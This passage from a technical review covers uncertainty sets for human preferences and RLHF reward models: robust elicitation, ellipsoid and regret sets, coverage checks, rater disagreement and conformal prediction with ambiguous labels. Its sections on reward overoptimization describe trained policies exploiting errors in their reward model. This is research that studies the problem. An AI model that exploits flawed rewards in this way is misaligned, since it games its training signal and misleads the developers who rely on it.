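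$$\text{utility}(A) \ge \text{utility}(B) - e_k, \qquad e_k \ge 0, \qquad \sum_k e_k \le \Gamma,$$

where $\Gamma$ is the total error budget. In the example, the set is no longer empty once $\Gamma$ reaches 1. They argue that this is less conservative than counting errors, because it allows mistakes between options of similar value but excludes large, implausible ones.

Chen and Liu model the errors directly. The probability of choosing A over B is

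$$\frac{1}{1+\exp\big(-(\text{utility}(A)-\text{utility}(B))/\sigma\big)},$$

which is the Bradley–Terry model with an error scale $\sigma$. They find the utility function and the $\sigma$ that together make the observed answers most likely. Contradictory answers cause no difficulty, but the result is a single estimate rather than a set.

| Repair | Result in the example | What determines the allowance for error |
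|---|---|---|
| At most one wrong answer | 0.3 to 0.4, or 0.5 | The modeller's choice |
| Total margin of $\Gamma = 2$ | 0.33 to 0.55 | An assumed error size and a chosen probability |
| Noise model with $\sigma = 1$ | Best estimate 0.44 | Data for $\sigma$ (fixed here for simplicity), an assumption for the form of the errors |

All three now favour Hill Farm, whereas the first three answers alone favoured Lake Dairy.

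*Robust framework for the joint learning of consumer preferences and market segmentation* (2025) combines two other fixes, weighting past choices by their relevance and allowing for customers who misjudge the features of the options they compare.

### What a confidence level can refer to

A limit on the number of wrong answers amounts to a hypothesis test, so it can have a confidence level. The test rejects any weights that contradict more than two of ten answers. If each answer is wrong with probability at most 11%, the test rejects the true weights at most about 9% of the time. The weights it does not reject therefore form a confidence region that contains the true weights with probability at least 91%, where the randomness comes from the person's mistakes.

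An analyst could estimate the error rate by repeating questions and use the estimate to choose the size of this set. But the rate probably varies between questions. Under the noise model, it approaches 50% when two options are almost equally good, and questions that split the set in half tend to compare such options. If the analyst assumes only that a correct answer is at least as likely as a wrong one, a test at $\alpha = 10\%$ must allow seven contradictions in ten answers, which rules out very little.

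Vayanos and colleagues suggest a formula for the margin with $K$ questions,

$$\Gamma = 2\sigma\sqrt{K}\;\mathrm{erf}^{-1}(2p-1),$$

where $\mathrm{erf}^{-1}$ is the inverse error function and $\sigma$ is now the standard deviation of random shocks to the utility of each option. They state that the errors fit within the budget with probability $p$. When they do, the set contains the person's true weights, so $p$ is meant to be a confidence level for those weights.

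The derivation treats the errors $e_k$ as normal variables that can cancel out, although the model does not allow them to be negative. This matters little for short surveys. With $\sigma = 0.1$, $p = 90\%$ and ten questions, the budget is 0.57. If the two options in every question differ by 0.1 in true utility, the person errs 24% of the time, and the budget covers five errors, which is enough with probability 98%. With 100 questions, the budget covers 18 errors but the person makes 24 on average, so it is enough about 10% of the time.

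Lin, Delage and Chan (2024), in *Conformal Inverse Optimization*, use past decisions, such as the routes drivers took, to estimate unknown parameters, such as the costs drivers attach to each road. They build a set around this estimate and use held-out data to choose its size, so that with a specified probability it contains some parameters that would make the next observed decision optimal.

This does not mean that the set contains the true parameters, or even those the next driver has in mind. In the supplier example, both suppliers are equally good at $u = 3/7$, so a set containing only that weight can explain every choice between them, whatever the people choosing wanted. Its coverage of decisions is 100%, but it gives no reason to prefer either supplier.

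Lin and colleagues construct a similar case to criticize single estimates. As data accumulate, a standard estimate converges to parameters under which all the observed decisions are equally good, and new decisions based on it can be arbitrarily poor. Widening the set around that estimate solves the problem in their example, but coverage alone would not require it. Their bounds on decision quality also assume, among other things, that people's average perception is not too far from the truth.

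Chen and Liu bound the distance between the true utility function and their estimate for a finite number of answers, under conditions on the lotteries and the form of the errors. This bound could in principle be used as the radius of a value set, but they optimize for the estimate itself.

### Housing policies and hospital beds

Vayanos and colleagues applied their method to allocating housing to homeless people in the United States. They used records of 22,165 adults to estimate 17 attributes of 25 possible policies, covering effectiveness, fairness and ease of interpretation. The people answering the questions were again simulated. After seven questions, the method always found the best policy if the answers contained no errors, and one of the best six if they did.

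In *Deploying a Robust Active Preference Elicitation Algorithm on MTurk*, Johnston, Blessenohl and colleagues (2023) tested the method on real respondents. They simulated 25 policies for allocating critical care beds during the COVID-19 pandemic, using British data from April to July 2020. Each policy ranked patients by age and days waited. Respondents saw the life-years saved, the overall survival rate and, for six age groups, the chances of survival and of getting a bed.

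The researchers recruited 250 workers through Amazon's Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small tasks, and kept 193 after removing repeat and careless responses. About half said they worked in healthcare. Each person answered ten questions chosen by the method and ten chosen at random, in either order, with three unrelated puzzles in between. From each set of ten answers, the researchers computed the policy with the best worst-case utility. Finally, each respondent chose between the two policies.

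Of the 155 people who expressed a preference, 94 chose the policy based on the method's questions and 61 chose the one based on random questions. The paper's headline figure of 21% is the difference between these two groups (33 people) divided by the 155. If everyone had chosen at random, a gap this large would occur about 1% of the time. The other 38 respondents were indifferent, in some cases because both sets of questions had led to the same policy.

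Both recommendations came from the same kind of value set and the same worst-case rule. The experiment therefore shows the benefit of choosing questions well, but not whether planning for the worst case beats using a single best estimate of each person's weights.

Neither set used the final answer, so it served as held-out data. It tested the decision but not the set's coverage, since a respondent can prefer the recommended policy even if the set excludes their true weights. Johnston and colleagues set $\sigma$ at 0.1, slightly above the value in the earlier simulations, because they could not check the value without knowing the respondents' true utilities.

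## Reward uncertainty sets from human comparisons of AI outputs

Developers of language models ask people the same kind of question that the analyst asked the café owner, but far more often. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people see two answers to the same prompt and pick the better one. The developer fits a reward model to these choices, then trains the language model to give answers with high rewards. The language model is called a policy because it assigns a probability to every possible answer to each prompt. A developer who doubts the reward model can build a set of plausible rewards and choose the policy whose worst-case reward over that set is highest.

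### Fitting rewards to choices

Let $r_A$ and $r_B$ be the rewards of two answers. Reward models usually rely on the same Bradley–Terry model that Chen and Liu used for risky choices, with the error scale set to 1. The log-odds that people prefer A then equal the reward gap $r_A - r_B$. People choose A 50% of the time when the gap is 0, 73% when it is 1 and 95% when it is 3.

If people prefer output A to output B in 70 of 100 comparisons, the reward gap that makes their choices most likely is $\log(0.7/0.3) \approx 0.85$. Its standard error is $1/\sqrt{100 \times 0.7 \times 0.3} \approx 0.22$, which gives a 95% interval from about 0.42 to 1.27. With 10,000 comparisons at the same rate, the interval shrinks to about 0.80 to 0.89. Both intervals assume independent choices and allow only for sampling error, not for disagreement between raters.

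Nobody can compare every answer a language model might give, so the reward model has to generalize. The usual theoretical simplification describes each answer by $d$ numbers, called features, and makes the reward a weighted sum $\theta \cdot \phi$ of the features $\phi$. In practice, the features usually come from a language model with its last layer removed. The fitted weights $\hat\theta$ minimize

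$$\sum_{i=1}^n \log\big(1+\exp(-\theta\cdot z_i)\big),$$

where $z_i$ is the feature vector of the chosen answer minus that of the rejected one.

### An ellipse of plausible rewards

Close to $\hat\theta$, this sum is roughly quadratic. In large samples, a standard test therefore keeps every $\theta$ that satisfies

$$(\theta-\hat\theta)^T H\,(\theta-\hat\theta) \le \chi^2_{d,\,1-\alpha}, \qquad H = \sum_i p_i(1-p_i)\, z_i z_i^T,$$

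where $p_i$ is the fitted probability of choice $i$. This confidence region is an ellipsoid. It is narrow in directions that many comparisons tested and long in directions that few did.

Suppose that people also compare a third answer, C, with B, and prefer C in 8 of 10 cases. Let $a$ and $c$ be the rewards of A and C relative to B. The 95% region is the ellipse

$$21\,(a-0.85)^2 + 1.6\,(c-1.39)^2 \le 5.99.$$

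The plain fit ranks C first, but C's worst case is 0.55 below B, while A's is 0.31 above B. A policy that always gives the same answer should therefore choose A. Giving A 86% of the time and C otherwise raises the worst-case average to 0.39, because the ellipse excludes the case where the rewards for A and C are both at their lowest.

The result depends on measuring rewards relative to B. If C is the zero point instead, C's worst case is 0 by definition, A's is −2.55 and B's is −3.32, so C has the best worst case under the same ellipse. Comparisons determine only differences between rewards, so a worst-case rule for rewards needs a reference point. Worst-case regret does not need one, and C also has the lowest worst-case regret here. Choosing C means giving up at most 1.47, while choosing A may mean giving up 2.55.

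### The guarantee and its assumptions

The theory of this approach for RLHF comes from Zhu, Jordan and Jiao (2023), in *Principled Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback from Pairwise or K-wise Comparisons*. They build an ellipsoid around $\hat\theta$ from the matrix $\Sigma = \frac1n\sum_i z_i z_i^T$ and choose the policy that maximizes

$$\hat\theta\cdot(\phi_\pi - v) - f\,\big\|\Sigma^{-1/2}(\phi_\pi - v)\big\|.$$

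Here $\phi_\pi$ is the average feature vector of the policy's answers, $v$ is the reference point and $f$ is the radius. The second term penalizes answers unlike those that people compared. If $\Sigma$ is not invertible, we have to add a small multiple of the identity matrix to it.

With confidence $1-\alpha$, the chosen policy's average reward falls short of the best policy's by at most

$$\frac{C}{\gamma}\sqrt{\frac{d+\log(1/\alpha)}{n}}\;\big\|\Sigma^{-1/2}(\phi_{*} - v)\big\|,$$

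where $\phi_*$ belongs to the best policy, $C$ is an unspecified constant and $\gamma$ is the smallest value that $p(1-p)$ can take. The last factor is small if the comparisons cover the kind of answers that the best policy gives. They do not have to cover bad answers. The proof also assumes that people choose according to the Bradley–Terry model, that rewards are linear in known, fixed features, and that both features and weights are bounded.

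Zhu and colleagues give an example with four possible answers in which the policy based on the plain fit loses at least 0.1 of reward on average for any number of comparisons, while the cautious policy's loss shrinks like $1/\sqrt n$. The plain fit can fail this way when people see an answer only once and happen to prefer it, because the fit then gives that answer the highest reward the bounds allow.

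They advise taking $v$ to be the most common feature vector in the data, which is B's in the example above. They also remark that subtracting $v$ does not change the resulting policy, which is true for a single reward function but not for the worst case over a set, as the switch from A to C shows.

The theorem does not give a usable radius. If reward gaps can be as large as 5, then $1/\gamma \approx 150$. Even with $C = 1$, the 95% interval for the gap between A and B after 100 comparisons would be $0.85 \pm 30$. Matching the ordinary interval of $\pm 0.43$ would take about 490,000 comparisons. So practical methods choose the size of the set in other ways.

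### A price instead of a radius

Many developers estimate uncertainty by training an ensemble of reward models and measuring how much their scores differ. Thomas Coste and colleagues compared three ways of combining the scores: the mean, the minimum, and the mean minus a multiple of the variance. Hahami, Zimmermann and colleagues derived all three from one formula in *A Unifying Lens on Reward Uncertainty in RLHF* (2026).

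They start from a distribution $p$ of plausible rewards for one answer. An imaginary adversary may replace $p$ with any distribution $Q$, but pays $\beta$ times the relative entropy between the two. The worst case is

$$\min_Q\big\{\mathbb{E}_Q[r] + \beta\,\text{KL}(Q\,\|\,p)\big\} = -\beta\log\mathbb{E}_p\big[e^{-r/\beta}\big],$$

where KL (for Kullback–Leibler divergence) denotes relative entropy. If $p$ is normal with mean $\mu$ and variance $\sigma^2$, this equals $\mu - \sigma^2/(2\beta)$. A very large $\beta$ gives the mean, and a very small one gives the lowest plausible reward.

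This set of distributions has a penalty coefficient instead of a radius, and it has no confidence level. Hahami and colleagues set this coefficient equal to the one RLHF already uses to penalize the policy for moving away from the starting model. They acknowledge that the two coefficients have different roles and that they equated them for simplicity.

The choice can determine the decision. With the estimates and standard errors above, A ranks first under the variance penalty if $\beta$ is below about 0.54, and C ranks first otherwise. A developer who lowered $\beta$ to relax the limit on policy change would also become more cautious about rewards.

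The normal approximation can fail too. Suppose eight of ten reward models score an answer at 3 and the other two score it at 0:

| $\beta$ | Exact worst case | Mean minus variance penalty |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 2.32 | 2.32 |
| 1 | 1.43 | 1.60 |
| 0.1 | 0.16 | −5.60 |

In the last row, the penalized score is far below the most critical model's score. With only five models, the estimated variance has a relative error of about 71%. The paper is purely theoretical, so it does not test whether the proposed coefficient works.

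### Regret over a set of rewards

Wang, Liu and Blanchet (2026), in *Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Regret Optimization for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, start with a Wasserstein ball of reward distributions. Only average rewards affect the result, so for each prompt the ball reduces to all lists of rewards whose absolute differences from the fitted rewards $\hat r_i$ add up to at most $\rho$. If the policy gives answer $i$ with probability $\pi_i$, its worst-case regret is

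$$\rho + \max_i(\hat r_i - \rho\,\pi_i) - \sum_i \pi_i \hat r_i.$$

Suppose three answers have fitted rewards of 2, 1.5 and 0. With $\rho = 1$, always giving the first answer has a worst-case regret of 0.5, because the second answer's true reward could be 2.5. Giving the first 75% of the time and the second 25% lowers the worst-case regret to 0.375. Maximizing the worst-case reward over the same set would split the probability equally between the first two answers, which yields less reward if the fitted rewards are right. Wang and colleagues prove that their rule never yields less reward than maximizing the worst-case reward if the reward model ranks the answers correctly.

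With $\rho = 4$, the probabilities become 54%, 42% and 4%, and as $\rho$ grows further they approach one third each. Greater distrust of the reward model therefore makes the answers more varied. In training, the method adds a bonus for high-scoring answers that the policy rarely gives, whereas the ellipsoid method penalizes unfamiliar answers.

The researchers choose the radius by validation. They score a small batch of the starting model's answers with both the reward model and a stronger one, and use the average discrepancy as a first guess at the radius. The radius then grows with the relative entropy between the current policy and the starting model. They tune the growth rate and the other settings on answers to held-out prompts, again scored by the stronger model.

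In their main experiment, they trained a language model with 500 million parameters on prompts from a public dataset of human preferences. A larger reward model stood in for people's true preferences. For each method, the table gives the highest true reward on the curve averaged over five runs, and the training reward model's score at the same point. Both are measured as improvements over the starting model.

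| Method | True reward | Training reward | Relative entropy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Regret set, growing radius | 1.43 | 2.53 | 32.5 |
| GRPO (no allowance for uncertainty) | 1.27 | 2.80 | 38.8 |
| PPO (no allowance for uncertainty) | 1.20 | 2.35 | 27.2 |
| Regret set, simpler version | 1.17 | 2.42 | 29.1 |
| Ensemble, variance penalty | 1.00 | 2.66 | 36.2 |
| Ensemble, mean | 0.94 | 2.55 | 33.3 |
| InfoRM | 0.87 | 2.90 | 44.7 |
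| Worst-case reward over the same set | 0.79 | 2.55 | 33.3 |

The regret objective did best, and planning for the worst-case reward did worse than ignoring uncertainty. But without the stronger reward model, a developer could not have known when to stop training and might have stopped well before or after these peaks.

### Reweighting the data

Mandal, Sasnauskas and Radanović (2025), in *Distributionally Robust Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback*, consider the case where the training data has the wrong mix of examples. Their uncertainty set contains all distributions within total-variation distance $\rho$ of the training data, so up to a share $\rho$ of the probability can move. With ten comparisons and $\rho = 10\%$, the worst case removes the comparison that the reward model predicts best and double-counts the one it predicts worst. They train the reward model with these adjusted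 weights, then train the policy in a similar way, with more weight on prompts where it does badly.

This protects against a change in what users ask. It offers little protection against errors in the rewards, because the second step takes the fitted reward model as given. A policy that exploits the same error on every prompt scores well under any weighting. The algorithm also reweights only the prompts in the data, so it does not account for new ones.

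The convergence theorem holds for linear rewards and a given $\rho$, but doesn't include a rule for choosing $\rho$. In experiments with models of 2 and 7 billion parameters, robust training improved reward models' average accuracy on unfamiliar datasets, most clearly on reasoning tasks.

### Distance from familiar answers

Miao, Ding and colleagues (2025), in *Information-Theoretic Reward Modeling for Stable RLHF*, train a reward model called InfoRM to compress each answer into a short vector $h$ that keeps what predicts people's choices and discards the rest. They observed that answers which exploit the reward model usually lie far from the starting model's answers in this compressed space. Their method therefore subtracts

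$$\gamma\sqrt{(h-\mu)^T S^{-1}(h-\mu)}$$

from the reward, where $\mu$ and $S$ are the mean and covariance of the starting model's vectors and $\gamma$ now denotes the strength of the penalty.

They prove that this is equivalent to a form of pessimism. If the reward is linear in $h$, the penalty has the same form as Zhu and colleagues' penalty, with $\mu$ as the reference point and $\gamma$ as the radius. But the shape of the implied ellipsoid comes from the starting model's answers, not from the comparisons people made, so the ellipsoid can be narrow in a direction that no comparison tested.

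The developer has to tune the strength $\gamma$. As a guide, Miao and colleagues count the answers that a chi-squared test flags as outliers at the 1% level. That test shows whether an answer is unusual for the starting model, not whether its reward is wrong.

With GPT-4 as the judge, the full method on Llama2-7B won 59.8% of comparisons with a standard reward model on helpfulness prompts and lost 10.9%, with the rest tied. Against InfoRM without the penalty, it won only 28.2% and lost 24.2%. The penalty mattered more on harmlessness prompts, where the full method won 39.2% and lost 16.3%.

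In the experiment by Wang and colleagues, the ensembles and an earlier version of InfoRM without this penalty both did worse than standard training. The two experiments used different models and judges, so neither ranking is likely to hold in general.

### Do the sets contain the true rewards?

Developers can measure coverage directly only in simulations, where they know the true rewards. Liu, Lu and Sun (2025), in *Uncertainty Quantification for Large Language Model Reward Learning under Heterogeneous Human Feedback*, simulated people with varying reliability and a linear reward with three weights. Their nominal 95% intervals for the model's parameters contained the true values 95.8% of the time with 200 comparisons, 94.8% with 400 and 95.2% with 600. Coverage of the rewards of four chosen answers was also close to 95%. Because the same model generated the data, these results show that the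 formula works when the model is correct.

Separate intervals for each answer are not enough for choosing among answers. Liu and colleagues recommend picking the answer whose interval has the highest lower end, and treat that lower end as the worst case over an ellipsoid of possible weights. With the multiplier of 1.96 from a single 95% interval, the ellipsoid contains all the true weights only 72% of the time with three weights and about 5% of the time with ten. Their theorem guarantees that a suitable multiplier exists but does not give its value.

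Their test for the difference between two answers also wrongly treats the errors in the two rewards as uncorrelated. It adds the variances on the grounds that the answers come from different language models, but both rewards depend on the same fitted weights. For two answers with identical features, the formula gives a wide interval even though the difference is certainly zero. For answers with opposite features, the interval is too narrow by a factor of $\sqrt2$. They also give a more cautious formula, which is safe in both cases.

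With real people, held-out choices can only test predicted probabilities. *RewardUQ* (2026) tests these for ensembles, random changes to one network, and a Bayesian version of the ellipsoid. Each method gives an upper and a lower bound on the probability that people prefer one answer to another. The test groups comparisons with similar lower bounds and checks whether the average bound in each group exceeds the share of choices that favored that answer. On a benchmark of held-out comparisons, the average excess was below one percentage point.

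However, this test does not penalize width, so bounds of 0% and 100% would pass. The test also averages over many pairs, and *Uncertainty-Aware Reward Modeling for Stable RLHF* (2026) warns that average coverage can hide large differences between individual answers. This is the same problem as with the hot days, except that training steers the model toward the answers whose rewards are too high.

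An interval that is valid for one quantity may not be valid for another. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026), a statistical survey, distinguishes uncertainty about a reward parameter, a win probability, a ranking of models and the value of a policy. The policy's value is what matters after training, but *RewardUQ* deliberately leaves out tests inside a training loop.

### Optimization moves the policy away from the data

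Suppose a reward model scores 99.9% of the starting model's answers correctly but greatly overrates the other 0.1%. In 1,000 held-out comparisons, only about two pairs would include an overrated answer, so the reward model would look almost perfect. But if a system draws 1,000 answers to each prompt and returns the highest-scoring one, it will return an overrated answer 63% of the time.

Training has the same effect as this kind of selection. Leo Gao and colleagues showed in 2023 that as the policy moved away from the starting model, its score from the reward model used in training kept rising, while its score from a stronger reward model rose and then fell.

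Wang and colleagues use a standard inequality to bound the damage. Let $h$ now be the size of the reward error on an answer, $\pi_0$ the starting model and $\pi$ the trained policy. For every $\lambda > 0$,

$$\mathbb{E}_\pi[h] \le \frac{1}{\lambda}\Big(\text{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_0) + \log\mathbb{E}_{\pi_0}\big[e^{\lambda h}\big]\Big).$$

If the overrated answers are wrong by 3, the average error under the starting model is 0.003. A relative entropy of 6.9 is enough for the policy to give only overrated answers, which raises the average error to 3.

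The best policy in their experiment had a relative entropy of 32.5. In principle, a policy with that relative entropy could give only answers that together had a probability of about one in 100 trillion under the starting model. No held-out sample of the starting model's answers would contain any of them. Much of the relative entropy may come from harmless changes of wording, but it is impossible to tell from the number alone.

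A developer can calculate exactly how much more likely each answer has become and reweight the held-out comparisons accordingly. Reweighting solved the problem for the café when hot days became more common, but it only works if the sample contains some of the answers that the new policy gives.

### Limits, pessimism and fresh comparisons

The most common remedy is to limit how far the policy can move, usually with a penalty on relative entropy. Miao and colleagues provide indirect evidence that the penalty's value depends on the task. On harmlessness prompts with Llama2-7B, their full method beat a standard reward model 65.8% of the time when the standard model was used without the penalty and 42.8% when it was used with it, so the penalty helped the standard model. On helpfulness prompts, the figure rose from 59.8% to 66.3% when the penalty was added, which suggests that it hurt the standard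 model.

Pessimism lowers the rewards of unfamiliar answers instead of forbidding them. It has the strongest theory of the three, but it depends on knowing where the reward model is uncertain. Jacob Eisenstein and colleagues found in 2024 that the members of an ensemble of reward models can share the same errors. If they all overrate an answer in the same way, the penalty disappears because they agree.

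New comparisons can correct the errors themselves. Zhu and colleagues suggest asking people to compare the pair of answers whose feature difference the existing data cover least. In the example with three answers, that pair is A and C, which nobody has compared directly. More comparisons of C with B would also help. If C won 80 out of 100, its worst case would rise from −0.55 to 0.77, and the cautious choice would change from A to C.

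*ActiveUltraFeedback* (Melikidze, Schneider and colleagues, 2026) tested several rules for choosing which answers to compare. For each prompt, 30 language models wrote answers, an ensemble estimated their rewards with upper and lower bounds, and a rule picked two of the answers. Data collected with the best rules matched or beat standard datasets with as little as one-sixth of the comparisons. These rules chose pairs with a large predicted difference in quality, and did better than a rule that chose the most uncertain pair.

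This is evidence that well-chosen comparisons save labels, but only weak evidence that they fix the shift caused by optimization. A large language model made the comparisons instead of people, and the answers came from a fixed group of models rather than from the policy being trained.

A guarantee about the finished policy requires people to compare its answers with the starting model's. If they prefer the new policy in 600 of 1,000 independent comparisons on typical prompts, a 95% interval for its win rate runs from about 57% to 63%. This interval is valid regardless of how training found the policy or whether the reward model was right, as with ROBIST's test of a finished decision. But if the developer adds these comparisons to the training data and optimizes again, the interval does not apply to the resulting policy.

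## What coverage means when people disagree

If people prefer a new policy in 600 of 1,000 comparisons, the other 400 choices may be mistakes, or they may reflect firm preferences for something else. The win rate is 60% and the interval around it is the same in both cases. A developer who wants a value set with a confidence level has to decide what the set should contain, and can check only some of the options against held-out judgements.

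### Three explanations of a 70-to-30 split

Suppose 100 people each compare answers A and B once, and 70 choose A. Under the Bradley–Terry model, they all share one reward function, with a gap of about 0.85 between A and B, and choose with some noise. But the same data could come from a population in which 70% are certain that A is better and 30% are certain that B is. Or 40% could prefer A while 60% have no preference and pick at random because the form does not allow a tie.

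In all three cases, each answer is an independent draw with a 70% chance of being A, so no test on these answers can tell the cases apart. With 10,000 people, the interval for the reward gap shrinks by the same amount in all three. More data reduces the sampling error but not the disagreement. If people fall into two groups with firm, opposite preferences, nobody's own reward gap lies inside the interval.

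Saravanan, Salla and Kota (2026), in *What Does Disagreement Mean?*, work out exactly which explanations fit a given split. Let $\mu$ be the share choosing A minus the share choosing B, here 0.4, and let $\kappa$ be the share of answers that would be ties if the form allowed them. Count each choice of A as $+1$ and each choice of B as $-1$, and let $\tau$ be the variance between people in their own average answer. Anonymous forced choices determine $\mu$, but they are compatible with every combination that satisfies

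$$0 \le \kappa \le 1-|\mu|, \qquad 0 \le \tau \le 1-\kappa-\mu^2.$$

For the 70-to-30 split, $\kappa$ can be anything up to 0.6, and $\tau$ anything up to $0.84 - \kappa$.

Two changes to the survey remove the ambiguity. Letting people state no preference reveals $\kappa$, and asking the same person twice reveals $\tau$. The rate at which two different people disagree is exactly $\tau/2$ higher than the rate at which one person disagrees with their own earlier answer.

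| Explanation | Choose A | Two people disagree | One person, asked twice, disagrees |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shared reward, noisy choices | 70% | 42% | 42% |
| Two firm groups | 70% | 42% | 0% |
| 40% firmly prefer A, 60% guess | 70% | 42% | 30% |

In a clear case, repeating a few questions can be enough to tell noise from disagreement. If the split were pure noise around a shared reward, ten people would all repeat their first answer only 0.4% of the time. This assumes that a person's two answers are independent given their views, but someone who remembers their first answer may repeat it, which makes noise look like a stable opinion. A stable difference may also come from different readings of the instructions rather than different values, as Saravanan and colleagues acknowledge.

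### Diagnosis without a true label

Dermatologists often disagree about a photograph of a skin condition, and a definitive test may be invasive or expensive. The usual solution is to treat the diagnosis with the most votes as the truth. In *Conformal prediction under ambiguous ground truth*, Stutz, Guha Roy and colleagues (2023) keep the disagreement in the data instead.

In the dermatology data, each dermatologist ranks the plausible conditions, with ties allowed. The $i$-th place is worth $1/i$ points, which tied conditions share equally, and the totals across dermatologists are scaled to add up to 100%. Suppose one dermatologist puts eczema first and psoriasis second, and another puts eczema and ringworm joint first. Eczema gets 1.5 points and the other two get 0.5 each, so the weights are 60%, 20% and 20%. A prediction set that contains only eczema fully covers the voted label, but covers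 only 60% of the experts' weight.

For each held-out case, their method, Monte Carlo conformal prediction, randomly draws one or more labels according to these weights and treats each as if it were the true diagnosis. It scores each label by the probability that a classifier gives it, then ranks the scores to find a threshold, as in ordinary conformal prediction.

With one label drawn per case, the probability that the set contains a label drawn the same way for a new patient is at least $1-\epsilon$. Drawing several labels per case makes the result depend less on chance, but those labels then share one photograph, so the old cases and the new one are no longer exchangeable. The provable guarantee falls to $1-2\epsilon$. Setting aside part of the held-out data to correct for this raises the guarantee to $(1-\epsilon)(1-\alpha)$, where $\alpha$ is the probability that the correction is wrong.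 *E-Values Expand the Scope of Conformal Prediction* (2025) recovers $1-\epsilon$ with several labels per case by using a different test statistic.

Stutz and colleagues tested the method on 1,949 cases with 419 possible conditions and a coverage target of 73%. Sets calibrated on voted diagnoses covered only 62% of the experts' weight. Calibrating on ten draws per case raised average coverage to the target and average set size from 2.66 to 4.57 conditions. The proven minimum coverage for ten draws at this target is only 46%, so support for the uncorrected version comes mainly from experiments.

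Here, a distribution of expert opinion replaces the true label. The guarantee applies to the labels that similar experts would give a new patient if their lists were combined by the same rule. If the rule ignored the order of the conditions on each list, the weight on eczema would drop from 60% to 50%, and the coverage of the same set would change even though the patient was the same. The guarantee is also an average, so if the experts gave melanoma 10% of the weight in every case, a set that always left it out could still have 90% coverage.

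In medicine, a biopsy can sometimes show that the experts were wrong. Astronomers who classify radio galaxies by shape have no such check, because they cannot look at a galaxy from another angle and the categories are themselves a human simplification. If all the experts share a bias, held-out labels from the same experts will not reveal it. Walls, Barry and colleagues (2026), in *Monte Carlo conformal prediction for quantifying uncertainty in radio galaxy classification*, applied the method to this problem and concluded that the difficulty of collecting enough expert opinions severely limits its use.

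### What a fitted reward averages

Reward models usually combine the choices of many people without recording who made which choice. Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, use "hidden context" to mean anything that affects a choice but is not an input to the reward model. They prove that if all pairs are compared equally often, the Bradley–Terry fit ranks options by Borda count, the average share of comparisons an option wins against the others.

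Suppose 60% of people rank three answers in the order A, B, C, and 40% rank them B, C, A. A wins 60% of its comparisons with each of the others. B wins 40% against A and 100% against C, or 70% on average. The fitted reward therefore puts B first, although most people prefer A to B. If the developer drops C from the survey, A comes first. With 10,000 comparisons of each pair, the usual 95% interval for B's lead over A runs from 0.27 to 0.34. The interval is narrow, but its position depends on which third answer the survey included.

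Comparisons also lose information about how much people care. In an example from Siththaranjan and colleagues, a chatbot advises students on college admissions. Most of the students have high incomes and would slightly prefer not to read about Pell Grants, a US aid programme for low-income students. If 80% of students lose one unit of utility from reading about the grants and 20% gain 20 units, the average student gains 3.2 units. But the comparisons record only that 80% prefer other content, so the chatbot learns to leave the grants out.

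Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that no algorithm can always recover the ranking by average utility from comparisons alone, even with unlimited data. *Clone-Robust AI Alignment* (2025) proves a similar result for a population's average reward. The ordinary fit does rank options correctly if people's deviations from the average are independent and follow the same reasonably well-behaved distribution for every option. The grants don't meet this condition because they matter far more to some people than to others.

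These results limit how a developer can choose the radius of a reward set. Wang and colleagues define the true reward as the average over all users and draw a ball around the fitted reward. In general, a developer cannot use held-out comparisons from the same population to determine the distance between the fitted and true rewards, and so cannot use them to determine how large the ball must be.

A model can at least identify answers that divide people. Siththaranjan and colleagues fitted a distribution of utilities to each answer instead of a single number, using data in which some raters judged helpfulness and others harmlessness. The answers themselves explained 89% of the variation in utility in the helpfulness data and 77% in the harmlessness data, but only 53% when the two were combined.

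They also tested prompts designed to elicit harmful answers. An ordinary reward model preferred the harmful answer to a safe one for 25% of these prompts. One version of their model did so for 32% when it scored answers by the average of the distribution, and for 13% when it used the lowest 1%. Planning for low utilities helped, but that 1% comes from a fitted distribution and is not a tested miss rate. A low explained share also does not prove that people hold different values, since careless answers can lower it too.

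### Rewards that choices cannot tell apart

Ambiguity remains even with only one person who never makes a mistake. If that person always prefers A to B and B to C, rewards of 1.5, 1 and 0 for A, B and C fit the choices, and so do rewards of 10, 1 and 0. With the first set of rewards, always giving B is better than giving A or C with equal probability, because B's reward is 1 and the mixture averages 0.75. With the second set, the mixture is better because it averages 5.

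In *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2022) determine which reward functions cannot be told apart even with infinite data of various kinds. They find that people's mistakes can help distinguish them. If people err more often when two rewards are close, as in the Bradley–Terry model, the error rate reveals the size of the gap. But they stress that this depends heavily on the exact form of the noise. For example, if everyone prefers A but answers at random 60% of the time through inattention, 70% of answers will favor A no matter how large the gap is.

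The comparisons must also link the options to one another. *ResponseRank* (2025) points out that if people compare poems only with poems and code only with code, the data provide no basis for comparing a poem with a piece of code.

Not all of this ambiguity matters. Skalse and colleagues show that most of the data sources they study contain enough information to find the best policy in a fixed environment, though error-free comparisons are an exception. Ambiguity that does no harm in one environment can still matter if the environment changes. Suppose an action ends well or badly with equal probability, and the data show only which actions an expert takes. A reward of 1 for either outcome has the same average as a reward of 3 for the good outcome and −1 for the bad one, so both explain the expert's behaviour. If the action later ends badly 90% of the time, the averages become 1 and −0.6.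 Held-out data on the expert's choices before the change would not show which reward is right.

### Four possible targets

A coverage statement about the next rater's choice is meaningful if the new rater and question are exchangeable with the old ones, but it may not be useful. If a question splits people 70 to 30, a set with 90% coverage has to contain both answers, and more data will not shrink it. *The Ghost Annotator* (2026) computes conformal scores for individual annotators in content moderation, which can help identify whose judgements a model fails to predict. But as with the two milk suppliers, a set that accounts for every choice need not contain anyone's actual reward function.

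The distribution of choices in a defined population is a more useful target, and it exists whether or not people agree. If 70 of 100 people drawn at random from that population prefer A, a 95% interval for the population's share runs from about 61% to 79%. The interval applies only to the question as those people saw it. The number of people matters more than the number of answers. If 20 people with firm views supply 10,000 answers, 70% of them for A, the interval should run from about 50% to 90%. Treating the answers as independent would give 69% to 71%.

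Robust optimization can use this target. Let $u$ be the judgement of a randomly chosen member of the population, and let the constraint be that this person finds the decision acceptable. The violation level $\epsilon$ is then the share of people who object. Once the decision is fixed, if 59 randomly chosen people all accept it, we can conclude with 95% confidence that at most 5% of the population would object. This test doesn't require a reward function or agreement among people, but it places no limit on how badly the decision affects those who object.

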